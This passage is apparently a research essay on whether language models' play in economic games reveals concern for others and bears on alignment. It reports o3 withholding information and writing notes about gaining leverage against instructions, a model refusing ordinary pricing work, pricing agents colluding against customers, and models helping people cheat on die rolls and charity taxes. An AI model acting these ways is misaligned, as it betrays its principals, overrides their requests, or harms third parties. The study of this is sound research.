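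The best policy is a simple one in which each agent asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others ask for, and submits its tasks once they are ready. An agent can request information in one round and submit both tasks in the next, so ten agents can complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A scripted version of this policy completed 204, which the researchers use as the optimum.

More capable models didn't reliably complete more tasks. Across eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result doesn't support the idea that capability improves performance here, but it can't rule out a fairly strong trend in either direction.

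OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini, also from OpenAI, reached 50%. These figures reflect both an agent's willingness to help and its skill at requesting information and submitting tasks. To separate the two, the researchers automated one part of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks.

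| Model | Normal condition | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When the system answered every request, o3 came close to the optimum, so it could clearly do the tasks. When the system sent the requests, a condition meant to isolate willingness to help, o3 reached 15% and o3-mini 17%. The large headline gap between the two models nearly disappeared in this condition, so it is weak evidence that the stronger model is less willing to help.

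The automated requests seem to have caused problems. o3-mini did much worse with them, even though the system was doing part of its work. o3-mini answered 77% of requests in this condition, so refusal can explain only part of its low score. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95% in the normal condition. Perhaps the large number of incoming requests distracted the agents from their own tasks.

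The share of requests an agent answers truthfully measures willingness more directly, and on this measure o3 does look less helpful than o3-mini. It truthfully answered 60% of requests in the normal condition and 62% when the system sent them, compared with 95% and 77% for o3-mini. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because another table for the normal condition gives 48% for o3 and 71% for o3-mini.

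The private notes that the models wrote before acting support the same conclusion. The researchers searched these notes for language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found it in 39.3% of o3's notes and 0.1% of o3-mini's. This is the best evidence that o3 often withheld information deliberately. But the table with these figures lists only 27 completed tasks per run for o3-mini and 34 for o3, while the main results list 103 for o3-mini. If the notes come from different runs than the main results, the ranking of the two models may not be stable.

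Some withholding may also have come from a misunderstanding. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". It may have thought that it would lose whatever it sent, although senders kept a copy.

A selfish agent can also have a reason to withhold information. Sending it has no direct effect on the sender's revenue, but the agents meet for 20 rounds and can remember who helped them. An agent might therefore hold out for something in return, or help in order to receive help later. When all the agents in a group of identical agents hold out, though, each finishes fewer tasks, and o3's poor results are consistent with this.

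Other comparisons between models from the same developer don't suggest that stronger models are generally less willing to cooperate. When the system sent the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% of the optimum and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86%. The low scores in this condition came mainly from OpenAI's models, so training may again explain them better than capability does.

The researchers also tried to improve cooperation. In one version, they added a protocol to the prompt that told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit tasks at once. In another, they left out the protocol and paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. The table shows the average number of tasks completed, out of an optimum of 204.

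| Model | Normal condition | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |

The bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to share, and o3 completed almost three times as many tasks with it. The researchers conclude that small incentives help models that are able but unwilling to cooperate. Yet with the bonus, o3 answered only slightly more requests, 69% instead of 60%, while the percentage of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better work on its own tasks, which the bonus didn't directly reward.

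GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved more with the protocol than with the bonus. The protocol doubled GPT-5 mini's output without changing its payoffs. If the model had withheld information purely for its own benefit, the bonus should have helped more than an instruction. It may instead have needed a clearer explanation of what the general request to cooperate involved.

In a third version, the researchers hid the other agents' revenues, which might encourage competition when visible. GPT-5 mini completed 49% more tasks and o3 22% more, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. But the researchers also hid public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so the gains can't be attributed to reduced competition alone.

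Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 come closest to showing concern for others. They helped nearly as much as possible when the system sent the requests, and paying them to share made little difference. An agent that cared only about itself would have had no direct reason to be so reliable. But an obedient agent would have behaved the same way, because the prompt told it to maximise the group's revenue. Researchers could separate obedience from concern by telling each agent to maximise only its own revenue and removing any chance of later reward, while keeping help free. If a model still answered every request, they could charge it a small fee for sending information and raise the fee until it stopped.

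## What prosocial play shows about alignment

Even if a model has a stable preference for outcomes that are good for others and acts on it outside games, the argument from generous play still needs its last premise, that alignment requires such a preference and that a model with it is at least close to being aligned. Whether that premise is true depends on what alignment means and on which people the preference covers.

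### A buyer's agent that favours the seller

People use "alignment" in at least three ways. On the intentions account, an aligned model does what its principals intend. On the values account, it has good values and acts on them. On the harm account, it avoids harming third parties, whatever else it does. The definition given earlier combines the intentions and harm accounts.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a machine, and the seller would accept as little as $800. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $200 difference is the surplus they divide. The buyer–seller game in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) has this structure. If a model bargaining for the buyer agrees to pay $920, the seller gets $120 of the surplus, or 60%, and the buyer gets $80.

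On the intentions account, the model has probably failed, because most buyers want to pay as little as they can. If the seller would have accepted $850, the model has cost its principal $70. Some models gave up most of the money in the ultimatum game, but here the model is giving up someone else's money.

The price alone doesn't prove that the model was generous, since it may have bargained badly. One could rerun the negotiation and tell the model to get the lowest price it can. If it then pays $850, it probably could have done so the first time. The buyer might also want to treat the seller well, perhaps because she will need spare parts later, but the model could ask her whether she does, as a loyal human agent would.

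How we judge the values account depends on which values are good. Someone who cares only about the total gain would be indifferent between a price of $810 and one of $990, because the price only moves money from one person to the other. Someone who dislikes inequality would choose $900, or perhaps $920 if the seller were poorer. But most people think good values include loyalty to a person who relies on you. The dictator in a dictator game who gives away $5 gives up her own money, whereas this model gives away the buyer's money without the buyer's agreement.

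The harm account doesn't rule out any of these prices. The seller gains from every price above $800, so even $810 doesn't harm her. The harm account would rule out inventing a rival offer to get her down to $810.

How much the buyer loses also depends on who represents the seller. If a copy of the same model did, it would try to give the buyer 60% of the surplus, a price of $880, so the two biases would roughly cancel. Against a hard bargainer, only the buyer's model would make concessions. A company that made 10,000 such purchases at $920 instead of $900 would lose $200,000.

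### Selfish play on request

A model can also look selfish because someone asked it to be. If the prompt for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tells the model to maximise its points, the intentions account implies that it should defect. By that standard, the models that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games did what they were asked.

Instructions also affect how models play the ultimatum game. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes several studies in which models rejected low offers unless the prompt explicitly told them to act as purely rational maximisers. A researcher who counts rejections as fairness would score the instructed models as less prosocial, even though they would satisfy a principal who wanted every available dollar.

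Trained habits may partly survive such instructions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) assigned cooperative or selfish personalities to models in a three-player public goods game. Cooperative players took longer than selfish ones to settle on similar behaviour. The paper suggests that biases from alignment training interact with explicit instructions rather than being overridden by them. This evidence is indirect, because cooperation may simply be harder to coordinate than free-riding. But if the suggestion is right, a principal can't fully control how generous her agent is.

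The harm account doesn't clearly settle whether defection is harmful, because a table of payoffs leaves out what the players owe each other. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator reduces her score from 3 points to 0. The same payoffs could describe a shop losing customers it had no right to keep when a rival charges less, or a business partner with a legitimate complaint about a broken contract. Chan and colleagues mostly avoid judging what a system should do in their games and leave that standard for society to decide.

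Concern for outsiders can stop a model from doing its job. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first tested whether models could set prices for a seller with no competitors. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, abandoned two of its three runs after refusing ten times in a row to continue. In one refusal, it wrote that its advice could take advantage of consumers. High prices cost consumers money, so the refusal may reflect good values, but the seller didn't get the ordinary business help it had asked for.

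A model can also be less prosocial than its principal wants. OpenAI's o3 was instructed to maximise the group's revenue but withheld information from other agents, which made it both less prosocial and less obedient. Prosocial behaviour can therefore be obedient or disobedient, depending on what the principal wants.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

A two-player game can't distinguish concern for a partner from concern for people in general, because the partner is the only person a generous choice can help. The difference matters in markets, where competitors can cooperate at their customers' expense. Fish and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can represent two competing firms that each choose between two prices. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other firm.

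In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents each set prices for a different firm over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise their own firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should collude or avoid a price war.

Each unit cost $1 to produce. If the firms competed only once, the equilibrium price would be $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt reminded the agents not to undermine profitability and led to profits close to the monopoly level. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and prices still averaged $1.69.

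Under the demand formula, if both firms charge the monopoly price instead of the competitive one, their combined profit rises by about $23 per period. Customers lose about $39, because they pay more and buy about 23% fewer units. The firms' cooperation therefore leaves firms and customers together about $16 worse off.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average, and it fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price up or down, as players do when they reward cooperation and punish defection.

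So the agents cooperated at least partly because they expected retaliation, and there is no sign that they cared about the other firm. The experiment shows that a high rate of cooperation can harm people outside the game. It doesn't show that a model with real concern for everyone would collude, since such a model would take the customers' losses into account.

The problem has not disappeared in newer models. When the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt about profitability, prices averaged $1.79. Profits were just under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, so GPT-5.2 seems to have colluded less successfully than GPT-4.

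In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt about profitability and in 29% with the prompt about undercutting. A warning in the prompt reduced the overpricing but didn't eliminate it. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active third seller lowered them further. The agents therefore responded more to changes in incentives than to a warning, as one would expect if they were pursuing profit.

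Agents can collude by dividing a market as well as by raising prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and split the market between them. Agents may also collude more easily if they can talk. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Andon Labs experiment, featuring Claude Opus 4.6, in which models communicated to collude. Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games. One case can't establish a link between cooperation in games and collusion, but it is a reason not to treat a high cooperation rate as a safety score. Agents can also cooperate in harmful ways that don't involve pricing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined in an unauthorised attack.

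Researchers could test whether a model gives weight to people other than its partner by adding an outsider to a standard game. Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still pays each player 3 points but takes 6 points from a third person, who makes no choice. If the partner cooperates, the two players and the outsider together get 0 points when the model cooperates and 5 when it defects. A model that gave weight only to its partner's points would cooperate, while one that weighted all three equally would defect.

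### Dishonesty on request

A model can be generous in games and still help its principal cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task in which a person reports ten die rolls and earns the reported number in cents for each roll. Honest reporting earns 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes earns 60.

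The team had 390 people write instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions. The team also gave the instructions to four language models. When the instruction writers said they were asking for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time.

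Human agents complied with instructions to cheat much less often. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives rates of 42% for people and 93% for GPT-4 in this task. The GPT-4 figure is slightly lower than the one in the paper's comparison of the four models. Many people thus gave up a bonus rather than cheat for someone else. When the instructions asked for honesty, both people and models almost always complied.

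The models did well on the narrowest version of the intentions account, because they did what their principals wanted. They failed on the harm account and on any ordinary version of the values account. GPT-4o always gave away half the money in Wang and colleagues' dictator games, but it helped with nearly every request to cheat.

The second task tested whether the models would help people cheat a charity, whereas a false die roll takes money from a research budget. People earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, which were taxed at 35% for the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about a quarter for human agents. They were more reluctant to cheat the charity than the experimenter, but complying was still the most common response for each of the four models.

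Köbis and colleagues also added reminders to the prompts. A general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. Models with a strong preference of their own against cheating shouldn't have needed such a specific ban. GPT-4 was easier to correct than the other three models, which doesn't suggest that honesty improves with each new release. But all four models date from 2023 or 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

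People also cheated more readily when they didn't have to ask for it. In another experiment, they either reported the rolls themselves or set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% set the dial to full accuracy. This makes the intentions account harder to apply, because a principal who tells an agent to maximise profit may intend it to cheat, may hope not to find out if it does, or may have forgotten to forbid it.

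### From games to real tasks

Few studies compare how a model plays economic games with how it behaves in negotiations, markets or work tasks, so the argument's fourth premise, that a preference shown in games carries over to real tasks, is largely untested. Chan and colleagues expected that evaluating a deployed system would require much more work to identify the relevant kinds of conflict.

The closest match is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, whose title states the positive result. But performing well in a team differs from treating people fairly. Members of a research team share a goal, unlike a buyer and a seller. Pricing agents that collude can also be a successful team for their firms while treating customers unfairly.

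Even predicting from one game to another is difficult. Affonso compared cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with play in the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. Models that cooperated more did not generally claim less, and he concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate traits. But he also reports that Anthropic's highly cooperative models claimed only 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more. Greater cooperation may therefore go with smaller claims when developers are compared, even though it does not across all the models.

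A low claim isn't necessarily generous either, because in the standard Nash demand game each player gets only what she claims. If both claim 32%, nobody gets the remaining 36%.

Three separate studies of GPT-5.2 allow a rough comparison. The model consistently defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas, but it cooperated in 54% of rounds in de Melo and colleagues' repeated games and kept prices above the competitive level in the market experiment. Someone who knew only the one-shot results might have expected it to undercut its competitor. The repeated games were a better guide, perhaps because they gave it a reason to cooperate similar to the one it had in the market. Games may predict conduct better when their incentives resemble those of the task, although three studies of one model are weak evidence for this.

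Researchers have checked whether some laboratory tasks predict how people behave outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating in the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Researchers could run a similar check on models by having the same models play the games and then do a real job, such as buying supplies from sellers who don't know they are part of a study. *The Language of Bargaining* includes an ultimatum game, a buyer–seller game and an exchange of resources in one framework. Its hypotheses concern how the language of a negotiation affects the outcome, but researchers could use the same framework to test whether models that offer more in the ultimatum game also concede more as buyers or sellers.

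Such a study would need many models. With 25 of them, a correlation of 0.5 between play and conduct would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. The uncertainty would actually be larger, because models from the same developer aren't independent. The researchers would also have to make the job realistic, since a model may behave differently if the job looks like a test.

### What the games are good for

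The games do have an advantage over asking a model about its values. When a user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead her to collude with other sellers, it said no and called collusion illegal and unethical. Fish and colleagues contrast this answer with the high prices that GPT-4 set as an agent. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because the pricing agents never made an agreement with each other. Still, a shop owner who relied on the answer would have expected lower prices than an experiment would have shown her.

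Games can also reveal that a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one. In games, GPT-5 Mini was much less cooperative than GPT-4o Mini. Affonso gives the example of a company that uses the older model to buy supplies and then upgrades to the newer one, expecting it to treat suppliers the same way. A game can detect a change in behavior even if it measures no real preference, as long as researchers keep the prompts and opponents the same. The company would then know to test the new model on its actual work before relying on it.

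Similar shifts occur in at least one commercial task. Affonso cites an experiment with AI shopping agents in which one fitness tracker got 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6% when GPT-5.1 did. Changing the model can therefore greatly change who benefits from its decisions, although the difference here has nothing to do with kindness.

The best argument for the games may be that AI agents will increasingly deal with each other. Marketplaces where both the buyers and the sellers are AI agents are beginning to appear. Their designers need to know whether the agents keep agreements, retaliate or collude, and whether a contract or a mediator improves the result. A game with known payoffs is a sensible way to test this. For this purpose, it matters little whether an agent cooperates out of concern or calculation, as long as the incentives in the market stay the same as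 in the game.

Models are also easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can reset a model to an earlier point, change one thing and run the game again, as Fish and colleagues did with the price-war notes. This lets researchers test directly what causes a choice instead of inferring it from the model's explanation.

### How much one generous choice should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strongly a generous choice supports the claim that a model cares about others. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose there are only two possibilities, real concern for others and a trained habit of choosing the generous option, and that they seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that a model with real concern would give generously in a dictator game 90% of the time, and a model with the habit 80% of the time. After one generous gift, the probability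 of real concern is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

The gift has hardly changed anything, because both kinds of model would usually make it. A test is more informative if the two kinds of model would behave differently. Suppose a model with real concern would cooperate in the last round of a repeated game 60% of the time, and a model with only the habit 10% of the time. If the model cooperates, the probability of real concern rises from 50% to

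0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

The table also shows what happens if the model doesn't make the prosocial choice. Each row starts from even odds.

| Result | Likelihood given real concern | Likelihood given habit | Probability of real concern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous gift | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No generous gift | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Cooperates in the last round | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Defects in the last round | 40% | 90% | 31% |

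Repeating the dictator game adds little evidence. Ten gifts would raise the probability to about 76% if they were independent, but a model with a fixed habit gives the same answer to nearly the same prompt each time, so the tenth gift adds almost nothing to the first.

The 86% depends heavily on the assumption that a habit would rarely last until the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in last rounds about as often as expected if it had kept copying its partner. If a model with such a habit would cooperate in the last round 50% of the time, the same result would raise the probability of real concern only to about 55%. Experimenters therefore have to rule out copying before they can treat last-round cooperation as strong evidence of real concern.

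A generous gift is much better evidence against plain selfishness. If a model with real concern would give generously 90% of the time and a selfish model only 5%, the gift is 18 times as likely from the model with real concern. Much of the disagreement about what generous play shows may arise because people compare real concern with different alternatives.

Even strong evidence that a model has real concern for others may say little about whether it is aligned. Suppose 70% of models with real concern are aligned, compared with 50% of those with only the habit. If the two kinds are equally likely, the chance that a model is aligned is 60% before any test. The generous gift raises it to about 61%, and cooperation in the last round to about 67%. Asking the model to cheat on a tax return, or giving it a buyer's money to spend, would test its alignment more directly.
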